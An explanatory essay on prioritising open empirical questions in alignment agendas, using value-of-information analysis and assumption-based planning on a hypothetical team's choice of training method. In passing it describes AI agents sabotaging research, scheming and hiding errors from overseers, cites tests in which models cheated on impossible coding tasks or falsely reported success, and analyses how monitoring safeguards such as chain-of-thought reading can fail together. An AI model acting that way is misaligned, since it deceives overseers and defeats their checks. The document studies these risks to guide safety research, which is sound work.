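# Deciding which empirical questions an alignment agenda must resolve and which it can defer

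## What an alignment agenda leaves unanswered

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Alignment is difficult to achieve because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They reward some outputs and penalise others, which changes the system's internal parameters, and then test the result. A system trained this way can learn a goal that fits the training examples but goes wrong on new ones, which Bengio and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation.

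The worry grows as AI systems take on work that people struggle to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a system confidently gives answers that it in some sense knows are wrong, and its human overseers check them without finding the errors.

### The parts of an agenda

An alignment agenda is a research programme for preventing such outcomes. It has an aim, assumptions about how AI will develop, methods, conclusions that the researchers hope to reach, and decisions that those conclusions will inform. Google DeepMind's agenda, laid out in a paper by Shah and colleagues, has all five. Its aim is to avoid harm severe enough to damage humanity. The researchers assume, among other things, that AI will go on developing within the current paradigm and that its abilities will not stop at the human level. Their methods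 are to train a model under the best supervision that people can give with AI help, then add monitoring and access controls in case the training fails. They want to end with an argument that a given system is safe, which the company would use to decide what protections the system needs.

Such an argument is a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the format dates from 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety frameworks.

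*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) illustrates how much an agenda may have to establish. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company would train the agent through debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. It would have to defend four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that good debating implies an agent that is mostly honest, that the agent will not become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The argument becomes convincing only if someone solves the open research problems on which these claims depend.

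Researchers can't answer every question an alignment agenda raises before acting on any of them, partly because there are too many. In its 2025 agenda, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) listed seven empirical problems and about as many theoretical ones, all from its work on debate. The team thought alignment could have ten times as many theorists without running out of existing problems.

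Many of the questions also concern systems that nobody has built. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch. Time may also be short. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, so they favour methods that a company could apply at short notice.

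With most technologies, developers can find the missing answers by releasing a product in stages, watching for harm and fixing what goes wrong. Shah and colleagues accept that approach for ordinary risks but reject it for severe ones, because the first harm observed might be a catastrophe. They cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since its scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Acting early is also risky, because precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless or counterproductive. Bengio and colleagues call this choice between waiting and acting early the evidence dilemma.

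### Empirical, conceptual and moral questions

Only some of the questions an alignment agenda leaves open are empirical, meaning that observation or experiment could answer them. One example concerns debates between AI systems. In theory, a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need an impossibly long time to refute it. UK AISI proposes building a dataset to find out whether such arguments occur in real debates.

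What "honesty" means for an AI system is a conceptual question that experiments can't settle, because researchers have to decide what counts as honest before they can measure how often a model is honest. Researchers currently design debate to produce correct answers, but an honest speaker can be mistaken. UK AISI wants a formal definition of honesty that captures this difference.

Whose intentions a system should follow is a moral question. Bengio and colleagues mention candidates including developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole, which do not always want the same thing. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, give the example of recommender systems that maximise clicks as their designers wish but that critics call misaligned with values such as social cohesion. Better data about clicks would not settle whether the designers' wishes or those values should take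 priority.

People easily mistake disagreements about what counts as progress for empirical ones. Jha and colleagues note that some researchers count a fall in a model's fabrications as progress in alignment, while others, who fear that AI systems will one day seize control, may object to the same change because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. The two camps can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the change is good, so a team would waste money by funding more measurements to settle the dispute.

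### Deferring, and what people confuse with it

Resolving an empirical question means gathering enough evidence to make the decision that depends on it. How much evidence is enough varies with the decision. A few promising trials may justify a larger trial but fall far short of justifying a release. Deferring a question means leaving it open on purpose, intending to return to it or have others answer it later.

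Shah and colleagues describe a similar choice. For any given risk, a developer can propose research and protections now or defer the risk until more evidence exists about the capabilities behind it. That evidence may show that the worry was unfounded, or it may suggest a new approach. One risk they defer is goal drift, in which a model reasons so powerfully while in use that its understanding of the world changes and its goals change with it. In 2025 they judged that models were nowhere near reasoning that well. In the meantime, they suggested watching how good models become at learning new skills on the fly.

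A deferred question can be hard to spot in a published agenda. The only visible sign is that nobody is running an experiment on it, and there can be four other reasons for that.

The first is to assume an answer, which settles the question for planning purposes. Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that AI capabilities will not jump far in a single step as long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually. They offer evidence for this and then plan only for the capabilities that the next several increases in scale could plausibly bring. Other assumptions are less obvious. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes two that current alignment training depends on. One is that good behaviour in training carries over to real situations. The other is that it survives when developers equip the model with scaffolds, the extra software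 that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. Both are empirical claims, and anyone who relies on the training without investigating them is in effect assuming they are true.

Deferring one question often means assuming an answer to another. Google DeepMind's researchers defer the novel risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and this is reasonable if capabilities improve continuously, as they assume. If capabilities leapt instead, those risks would arrive before anyone had returned to them.

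An overlooked question is one that nobody has asked, so unlike a deferred question, nobody can plan to return to it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming, by which they mean covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten presuppose the same theory of how models behave, and nobody has noticed, the combined case is much weaker than it looks because the results are not independent. Whether that theory holds is then an overlooked question.

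Judging a question irrelevant is different again, because the researchers have considered it and given a reason for leaving it out. Shah and colleagues do this with mistakes, such as an AI agent overloading a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They argue that ordinary safety engineering copes well with such errors and that severe harm from them is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They also exclude structural risks, which arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, because a single developer can do little about them and the remedy often requires new norms or institutions. They put both "out of scope", but they judge that mistakes matter little for severe harm, while their exclusion of structural risks is closer to a deferral, provided that somebody else takes up the work.

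Finally, a team can abandon a question with no plan to return to it, and sometimes that is right. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. As Bowkis and colleagues recount, the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea, which left no reason to study the aether's properties. Teams also abandon questions through neglect. A team defers a problem as "future work," its members change jobs, and two years later the problem has been dropped without anyone deciding to.

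### A team with a choice to make

Suppose a team at an AI company is training a model to help with alignment research: designing experiments, interpreting results, and judging whether the company's next model is safe. People are bad at checking much of this work. An experiment can look well designed but measure the wrong thing, and experts may disagree about what a result implies.

The team can train the model in two ways. The faster way is to use tasks whose results people can check, such as predicting how models will score on existing honesty tests. The team would then trust the model's good behaviour to carry over to tasks that people cannot check, such as designing a new test that would reveal dishonesty. The slower way is to supervise the hard tasks directly, breaking each into smaller judgements that people can make with AI help. This would take months and a great deal of expert time,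 but the team considers it safer because it relies less on good behaviour carrying over. Bowkis and colleagues, who treat the two approaches as the leading candidates, find unsolved problems in both.

The choice depends largely on whether good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, which the team does not know. The team cannot measure this directly, because it would have to score the model on tasks it cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing instead on tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, with the non-expert standing in for people who must supervise a superhuman system. But UK AISI points out that tasks people can oversee easily may be unusually well suited to alignment methods, and so may hide the failures that matter. The team cannot rely on trial and error either, because if it wrongly judged a misaligned system to be safe, the system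 could be in use before anyone caught the mistake.

The evidence so far is mixed. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that training on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, with gains beyond the domains used in training. That is encouraging, but benchmarks have scoring rules, so the result concerns tasks that somebody can check. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It showed that two models can go through identical alignment fine-tuning, the late stage of training that teaches desired conduct, and still end up with different values because of documents about their intended principles that researchers had trained them on beforehand. Checkable examples therefore do not by themselves determine what a model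 will do elsewhere.

There are also signs that AI systems behave worse as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from spring 2026 on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt wrote, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, that AI systems were improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. This is one researcher's impression, but it describes what the team fears.

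The team can also draw on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text the model produces as it works through a task step by step before answering. Overseers read it for signs of deception or cheating, but Arb Research notes in its 2025 review of the field that this helps only while the text accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

The team lists four open questions in no particular order, but it cannot study them all before it must choose a method. Which question it should study first depends on how much each answer would improve that choice (its value of information) and on which of the team's claims are load-bearing, meaning that the plan would change if they proved false.

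- Does good behaviour on tasks that people can check carry over to tasks that they cannot?
- Does the model's written reasoning accurately reflect how it reaches its answers?
- When the slower method breaks a hard judgement into parts, can people judge the parts more reliably than the whole?
- Could long reasoning while the model is in use change the goals that it acquired in training?

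## What an answer is worth to a decision

The example team wants to know whether good behaviour carries over to tasks that people cannot check, because the answer could change which training method it picks. Value-of-information analysis measures how much the answer is worth to that decision. It compares the result the team can expect if it chooses now with the result it can expect if it learns more first.

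### A perfect answer

The analysis needs a value for each possible outcome of each choice. Suppose the fast method is worth 100 to the team if good behaviour carries over and −200 if it does not, because the company would then rely on a model whose safety research is subtly wrong. The slow method takes months, but we assume for simplicity that it works whether or not good behaviour carries over, so it is worth 20 in both cases. The team puts the probability of carry-over at 0.8. These figures are invented, and only the relative sizes of the values matter.

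| Plan | Behaviour carries over (probability 0.8) | It does not (probability 0.2) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 100 | −200 | 40 |
| Slow method | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Learn the answer, then choose | 100 | 20 | 84 |

The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability. For the fast method it is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−200) = 40. This is more than 20, so a team that had to choose today should pick the fast method.

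If the team could learn the answer first, it would use the fast method when behaviour carries over and the slow one when it does not. Before it learns the answer, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, so the answer is worth 84 − 40 = 44. All of this gain comes from the one case in five where the team switches to the slow method and gets 20 instead of losing 200. In the other four cases, it would have picked the fast method anyway.

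The figure of 44 is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. In general,

EVPI = E[ maxₐ U(a, s) ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, s) ]

where a is an action, s is the true state of the world, U(a, s) is the payoff of that action in that state, and E is the probability-weighted average. In the first term the decision-maker learns the state and then picks the best action. In the second they pick one action and then find out. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, credit Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with the first detailed account of these ideas, in 1961.

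EVPI assumes that the decision-maker learns everything at once. Usually a team wants to know what one particular unknown is worth, which is the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. If x is the unknown in question,

EVPPI(x) = E[ maxₐ E[ U(a, s) | x ] ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, s) ]

The vertical bar means "given". The decision-maker learns x, works out the expected payoff of each action given x while everything else stays uncertain, and picks the best. The team has only one unknown so far, so the EVPPI of that unknown is also 44.

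### An imperfect study

In practice the team has to use an imperfect test, such as the one on expert-judged tasks that Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Suppose the model passes 90% of the time if good behaviour carries over and 30% of the time if it does not.

The test has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 of passing and 0.22 of failing. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability of carry-over from 0.8 to 0.72 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.92, which makes the fast method worth about 76.9. A fail lowers the probability to 0.08 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.36, which makes the fast method worth about −91, so the team switches to the slow one and gets 20. The expected value with the test is therefore 0.78 × 76.9 + 0.22 × 20 = 64.4, compared with 40 without it, so the test is worth 24.4.

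This is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. The formula is the same as for EVPPI, except that the decision-maker learns the study's data, y, instead of the truth about x:

EVSI = E[ maxₐ E[ U(a, s) | y ] ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, s) ]

A study's expected net benefit is its expected value minus its cost. A test that costs 10 has an expected net benefit of 14.4, leaving aside what the team loses by waiting for the result. As Jackson and colleagues note, no study can be worth more than perfect information, which here is worth 44. If every plausible study of a question would cost more than that, the team can drop the question without designing one.

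Each increase of ten percentage points in the 30% figure lowers the test's value by 4.4. At about 85%, the test is worth nothing, because a failed test no longer gives the team enough reason to switch. The true figure could be well above 30% if UK AISI's worry about easily overseen tasks is justified.

### Questions worth nothing, alone or at all

Resolving a large uncertainty can be worth nothing to someone with a decision to make. Ronald Howard argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to that person, because the consequences matter too.

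Suppose the team is also unsure how much time the fast method would save, so that its payoff if all goes well is either 90 or 110, with even odds. At 90, the fast method has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 90 − 40 = 32. At 110, it has 48. Both beat the slow method's 20, so the team would choose the fast method either way, and the EVPPI of this question is zero. Even if the question is interesting and easy to answer, the team should not work on it for the sake of this choice. It could still matter to another decision, such as how many staff to hire.

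Two questions can be valuable together even if each is worth nothing alone, so it would be a mistake to discard every question that scores zero on its own. Suppose someone has tossed two fair coins and covered them, and a bet pays 10 if the coins match and loses 12 if they differ. The bet loses 1 on average, so a sensible person declines and gets 0. Seeing one coin does not help, because the other still matches it half the time and the bet still loses 1 on average. Seeing both coins is worth 5, because the person can then bet only when the coins match, which happens half the time and pays 10.

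Questions like these are complementary, and the team's second question may be one of them. The team could search the model's written reasoning for signs that the model behaves well only when people can check its work, but this is of little use unless the written reasoning is accurate. Checking its accuracy, in turn, helps little if nobody then reads it. A team that valued the two projects separately might fund neither.

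Values can also overlap. Two perfect tests of whether behaviour carries over are worth 44 each, but still only 44 together, because the second repeats the first. The value of a research programme is therefore not always the sum of the values of its projects, and a team has to estimate the value of at least the plausible combinations.

### Why free evidence should not hurt

In all these examples, the value of an answer was either positive or zero. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally when evidence is free, because a rational decision-maker can't expect to do worse by looking at it before choosing. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide to action than one based on less. Torsell (2024) reports in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that others had reached this result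 earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in a neglected 1931 paper.

The proof is short. Suppose a free experiment has several possible results. Write P(e) for the probability of result e, and V(a | e) for the expected payoff of action a given that result. The expected payoff of an action today is its average over the possible results, so someone who chooses now can expect

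maxₐ Σₑ P(e) V(a | e)

Someone who waits for the result can pick the best action for each one, and can expect

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ V(a | e)

The first expression uses a single action for every result, while the second uses the best action for each result, so its total over all the results can't be smaller. It is larger unless one action is best whatever the experiment shows.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares choosing an action after seeing an experiment's result to a government setting tax rates separately for each state. The states correspond to the possible results. If the government sets the best rates for each state, total income will be at least as high as under any single set of rates for the whole country.

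The theorem holds only on average. In 8% of cases, the team's test will fail a model whose good behaviour does carry over, and the team will get 20 instead of 100. It should still run the test if it is free, because the disasters the test prevents outweigh these losses.

The proof also rests on assumptions that can fail. One is that looking takes no money or time and means missing no other opportunities. Another is that learning a result doesn't change the payoffs. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader would enjoy the novel more, but not after finding out who the villain is, so it makes sense to turn down a free plot summary. A third assumption is that looking doesn't change the facts. Schwarz imagines someone choosing between two boxes whose contents depend on whether a predictor expected them to look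 out of the window first. Under some theories of rational choice, that person does better by not looking, even though the weather itself is irrelevant.

Good also assumed that decision-makers know they will interpret the evidence correctly and act on it sensibly. Ahmed and Salow show what can go wrong with a clock that has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position either way. The person is offered two bets, one that the hand is on an odd number and one that it is on an even number. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, so neither is worth taking before looking. If the hand points at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the person becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even and buys the losing bet. The same happens at every position, so the person would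 have done better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether perception works like this. Ahmed and Salow reply that they only need the matter to be unclear, because a principle that depends on it is then not the truism it seems to be.

A more ordinary version of the problem arises when everyone on a research team is keen to move fast and will talk themselves into reading any result as a pass. Suppose such a team puts the probability of carry-over at only 0.6. The fast method is then worth −20 and the slow one 20, so without a test the team should choose the slow one. Running the test would lead it to choose the fast method instead, lowering its expected payoff by 40. The team could guard against this by writing down beforehand which results would lead it to choose each method.

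### The experience of health research

Health economists have used these calculations more than almost anyone. They see the purpose of a clinical trial as improving later decisions about which treatments a health service should offer, so they value a trial by how much it improves those decisions. Minelli and Baio (2015) describe the usual procedure in *Value of Information*, using a cancer screening programme as an example. Analysts first estimate the unknowns, such as how often the test misses a cancer and how common the disease is. They then convert the consequences into costs and quality-adjusted years of life. In Britain, a programme counts as good value if each such year costs less than a threshold, typically £20,000 to £30,000. Finally, the analysts vary the unknowns within their plausible ranges to see which ones could make the decision wrong, and what correcting it would be worth.

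The British health service tried the method on its own research priorities. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) applied it to four topics a public funder was considering, including screening for an eye disease and antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. Each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks, and all were ready in time for the funder's meetings.

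A second pilot, *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington and colleagues, 2005), reanalysed six cases for the body that decides which treatments the health service in England and Wales should use. Perfect information was worth £2.8 million for a new way of processing cervical smears and £865 million for drugs that prevent further strokes. An earlier assessment had recommended more research on the smears, but the pilot suggested this should not be a priority. In other cases the analysis showed which treatments a future trial should compare and which measurements it could leave out.

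These totals are large partly because one answer can improve decisions about many patients. In *Setting Research Priorities in Global Health*, Woods, Rothery and colleagues (2018) therefore tell funders to start by identifying which decisions a study could influence, and for which populations. They then add up the value across those decisions and compare it with the health the same money would have bought elsewhere. An alignment team can do something similar. If three companies face the same choice between training methods, and all would act on the result, the test is worth about three times as much to them together as to any one of them.

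Despite the successful pilots, most research funders have not adopted the method. Andronis (2015), in *Analytic approaches for research priority-setting*, found that none formally used it or its main rival, and that expert panels still chose projects by discussion. That same year, Minelli and Baio wrote that no serious obstacles to wider use remained. They seem to have been too hopeful, since Fleurence and Selby later reported in *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization* that funders still did not use such methods routinely. According to Minelli and Baio, regulators have adopted it more readily, using it to decide whether to adopt or pay for treatments.

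Value of information analysis has been slow to catch on partly for practical reasons. It takes time and trained people, and the results can be hard to interpret. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (2015) attributes the slow uptake partly to the measures having no upper limit, which leaves readers with no obvious scale for judging whether a figure is high. The designers of a scoring tool for Australian research proposals, described in *Embedding stakeholder preferences in setting priorities for health research*, left value of information out of their main exercise because few people know the concept and including it might count the same benefit twice.

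Other reasons are more fundamental. Andronis notes that the method favours common diseases over rare ones, since more people gain from the answer, and that it doesn't count fairness or the training of new researchers as benefits. It is also very hard to check whether a prediction of a study's value came true, because nobody sees what would have happened without the study. Andronis thinks funders could deal with most of these problems by treating the result as one consideration among several. That seems right, though it means the method will rarely settle an argument by itself.

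Claxton and colleagues concluded in 2005 that analysts found it harder to define the decision, combine the evidence and describe their uncertainty than to apply the formulas. An alignment team will find these steps harder still, because health economists have past trials to draw on and an agreed price for a year of healthy life, and the team has neither. The team should expect a rough ordering of its questions rather than a precise budget.

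### Objections

The payoffs are invented, since nobody can observe that the loss from a failure is 200 rather than 150 or 2,000. Andronis answers a similar complaint in health research by saying that guesswork is unavoidable when judging future studies, and that analysts should state their assumptions openly and make them plausible. He also says that people accept other economic analyses that nobody has validated, but this is a weaker point because acceptance doesn't make an estimate right.

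A better reply is to vary the invented number. If a failure costs 100 instead of 200, a perfect answer is worth 24 instead of 44. If it costs 300, the answer is worth 64, and it stays at 64 at any higher cost, because the team would then use the slow method by default. So the team can be very unsure about the cost of failure and still conclude that the question matters. An imperfect test, however, has to be more accurate to be worth running when the possible failure is worse. After a pass, there is still about an 8% chance that behaviour does not carry over. If a failure would cost more than 940, that chance is too high, so the team should use the slow method even when the model passes, and the test is worth nothing.

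**The best option may not be on the list.** The calculation compares only the actions that someone has thought of. Claxton and colleagues warned in 2005 that leaving out an alternative may greatly change the value of research, even if it doesn't change which treatment looks best. The omission can make the estimated value too high or too low. Suppose the team has overlooked a mixed method, in which people check a sample of the fast method's results, with a payoff of 80 if behaviour carries over and 0 if it does not. Its expected payoff is 64, which makes it the best choice today, and the value of a perfect answer falls from 44 to 20. Suppose instead that the team has overlooked a repair programme with a payoff of 150 if behaviour does not carry over and -100 if it does. The team would not choose it today, but would if it knew that behaviour does not carry over, so the value of a perfect answer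 rises from 44 to 70.

Claxton and colleagues recommend considering a wide range of options before doing any calculation. This helps, but the range will still leave out options nobody has thought of, and exploratory research is often valuable because it finds them. A low figure therefore means that an answer would not help the team choose among the options it has listed. Someone who thinks the list is poor has a good reason to look for better options first.

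**Research can do harm.** A study can delay something useful, or its methods can help people build more dangerous systems. Good's theorem covers only evidence that takes nothing to obtain and leaves the world as it was. When the harm is separate from the choice at hand, the team can subtract it from the study's value. If the expected harm were 30, it would outweigh the test's value of 24.4, and the team should not run the test. When the study changes the situation, the team has to recalculate the study's value. For instance, if the company later trains its models on the published test, models that behave badly elsewhere will pass more often, and the test will be worth less for every later decision.

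The harder problem is deciding whose losses count. Minelli and Baio give the example of lost working time, which matters a great deal to society but does not appear in an analysis from the health service's point of view. Similarly, a team that counts only its own company's payoffs will overrate research that endangers everyone else.

The team may not be able to justify a probability of exactly 0.8, only a range from 0.6 to 0.9. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) suggests calculating the value of information for every probability the evidence allows, then comparing the full range of values with the cost of the research. For the team, a perfect answer is worth between 22 and about 59, and the imperfect test between 8.2 and 35.2. Both are worth most when the probability is about 0.73, where the fast and slow methods have equal expected payoffs. Checking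 only the two ends of the probability range would miss this peak. Iskandar proves that the lowest value of perfect information always occurs at one end of the range, but the highest may occur inside it. In his worked example, checking only the ends gave a maximum of £349, when the true maximum was £514.

Besides the range, the team needs a rule for acting on vague probabilities. A cautious team might judge each method by its worst expected payoff within the range. It would then choose the slow method, because the fast one could be worth as little as −20. A perfect answer would be worth 48 to this team. A different rule would give a different figure, so Iskandar advises analysts to choose the rule before they see the results. Even Good's theorem can fail under some of these rules. Ahmed and Salow note that Good himself raised this concern in 1974.

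The team can sometimes decide even with a vague probability. If the test costs 5, it is worth running at any probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and if it costs 40, it is not worth running at any probability in that range. The team needs to narrow down the probability before deciding only if the cost is between 8.2 and 35.2.

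## How to tell whether a conclusion rests on a claim

A real agenda contains dozens of unknowns, and calculating the value of information for each one takes effort. A team therefore needs a quicker way to find the few claims that could overturn its plan, so that it can do the calculation only for those.

### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extrapolating current trends into one likely future, which works badly when the future is very uncertain, as it was after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, started instead from an existing plan and asked which assumptions it depended on. Their method has five steps:

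1. Identify the important assumptions. An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, and it is important if the planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false.
2. Find out which of these are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false before the planning horizon, the furthest date that the planners consider.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how vulnerable an assumption is.
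4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold (or to fail, if the planners would welcome that).
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar illustrates the last three steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, and phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow their car on Friday if yours breaks down is a hedging action. Dewar also replaced the word "important" with "load-bearing".

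A claim needs attention only if it is both load-bearing and vulnerable. Every plan depends on the sun rising tomorrow, but that claim isn't vulnerable, so nobody needs to monitor it. The example team doesn't need to know how much time the fast training method saves, because no plausible answer would change its choice. If the list of claims is still too long, Dewar and colleagues rank them by risk, roughly a claim's importance multiplied by the probability that it fails before the horizon. The horizon matters because almost any assumption could fail over a long enough period.

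People can misjudge which assumptions are vulnerable. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy had overrun the continent, the Europeans had asked the Americans to leave, or American voters had demanded a withdrawal. Instead, the Soviet threat disappeared, which few people would have called the most likely possibility. Dewar and colleagues therefore warn planners against shortening their list of assumptions too early.

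The researchers tested the method on a draft of the Army's future doctrine, dated September 1990. From the documents and conversations with their writers, they listed 23 assumptions, of which the drafters had stated 15. To find the vulnerable ones, they asked 16 experts at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out what the Army should now be doing. The questions showed which changes the experts thought plausible. By matching these changes to the assumptions, the researchers chose four assumptions to study in detail.

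One of the four assumptions was that American long-range weapons would remain effective. Signposts for this were easy to define, because a rival usually demonstrates a technology some time before putting it into service. The obvious shaping action was research to defeat countermeasures that rivals might develop. Another assumption was that the Army would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. Participants in a three-day workshop could not find any single event that would clearly signal the end of that role. If the United Nations stepped into one conflict in place of the United States, that would be some evidence, but even a few such cases would not be conclusive.

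It is hard to know how well the method works. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth, so they judge it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a review in late 2000 that found a manufacturer's plans depended on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so. This anecdote shows that the method can reveal an assumption that competent planners have missed, but not how often it does.

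### The negation test

The first step of the method includes a test that works on any argument: you suppose that a claim is false, redo the argument without it, and see whether the conclusion changes. The team's conclusion rests on the claim that good behaviour carries over to tasks people cannot check, because the team should switch to the slow method if that claim is false.

The person applying the test has to say how the claim is false, since a claim can fail in several ways with different consequences. For example, good behaviour might carry over to most uncheckable tasks but not to designing tests of honesty. The team might then keep the fast method and supervise that one task directly. Dewar and colleagues pair each assumption with each way it could fail.

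The test also misses claims that matter only in combination. Suppose the team argues that any sabotage by the model will be stopped in time, and that this depends on three claims:

- **A:** Staff act quickly on warnings.
- **B:** The model's written reasoning is accurate, so people who read it will notice a plan to sabotage.
- **C:** Automatic checks on the model's actions detect sabotage.

The conclusion follows from A together with either B or C. The argument fails without A, but it still holds if only one of B and C is false. A team that tests the claims by supposing them false one at a time will therefore decide that the conclusion doesn't rest on B or C and may defer both, even though the argument fails if both are false.

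Dewar and colleagues knowingly accept this weakness. If there are M ways assumptions can fail, there are 2<sup>M</sup> − 1 combinations of failures. With 23 that is more than eight million, so they study each failure alone and consider a combination only when someone can show that it has special effects. That may be reasonable for an army's doctrine, but it is a poor rule for safety arguments, because engineers deliberately build safeguards that back each other up, and the test misses exactly these cases.

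Computer science offers a more complete approach. *An Assumption-based TMS* (De Kleer, 1986) describes a truth maintenance system, a program that records what a reasoning program has inferred and why. The system labels each conclusion with every minimal set of assumptions that is enough to derive it, leaving out any set it has found to be contradictory. A set is minimal if removing any assumption would leave too little to derive the conclusion. In the team's argument, the minimal sets are {A, B} and {A, C}.

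If a claim appears in every minimal set, as A does here, the argument fails without it. Claims that appear in none of the sets can be removed without affecting the argument. The rest matter only in combination. To find the smallest combinations whose failure would defeat the argument, the team lists every combination that includes at least one claim from each set, then discards any that contains a smaller combination on the list. Here that leaves A alone, and B and C together.

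Listing every minimal set can be impractical for a large argument because the work generally grows exponentially with the number of assumptions (Provan, 1988). But a team can get much of the benefit by testing pairs of claims as well as single claims. With 23 assumptions there are only 253 pairs, and the team could start with those in which one claim is supposed to support the conclusion if the other fails.

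Many claims are matters of degree, so supposing them true or false is too crude. Sensitivity analysis varies a number to find where the decision changes. The example team estimates that the probability of carry-over is 0.8 and the loss from failure is 200. Its choice would change if the probability fell to about 0.73 or the loss rose to 300. The probability needs the more careful estimate, because a fairly small error in it would change the decision.

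Varying one number at a time, like negating one claim at a time, can miss combinations that change the conclusion. If the probability is 0.75 instead of 0.8, the fast method is worth 25, which still beats the slow method's 20. If the loss is 250 instead of 200, the fast method is worth 30. But if both are true, it is worth only 12.5, and the team should switch to the slow method.

### Independent support and shared assumptions

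In a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), the philosopher William Wimsatt used reliability theory to compare two ways of supporting a conclusion. One is a chain of reasoning, in which every step has to be right. If each of m steps has an independent probability p of being wrong, the whole chain is sound with probability (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>. An argument with ten steps, each 95% reliable, is therefore only about 60% reliable. Such arguments are usually less reliable than their weakest step.

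The other way is to have several independent lines of support, any one of which is enough. If each of m lines fails with probability p, they all fail with probability p<sup>m</sup>, which shrinks as more lines are added. Wimsatt calls a result robust if people can reach it in several independent ways.

Suppose the team has three safeguards against sabotage: people read the model's written reasoning, software checks its actions, and experts review a sample of its work. If each misses a given act of sabotage 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If one safeguard turns out to be useless, the figure rises to 1%. If the team had only one safeguard and it turned out to be useless, the figure would rise from 10% to 100%. A conclusion therefore depends less on each claim when other claims independently support it.

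Now suppose that all three safeguards use the same records of what the model did. If those records are incomplete 5% of the time, and all three safeguards then fail, the sabotage goes unnoticed with probability

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5.1%.

This is roughly 50 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared assumption. Halving the failure rate of every safeguard would reduce the total only to about 5.0%, while halving the chance of incomplete records would reduce it to about 2.6%. The team should therefore study the records first, even though they might not appear on a list of its safeguards.

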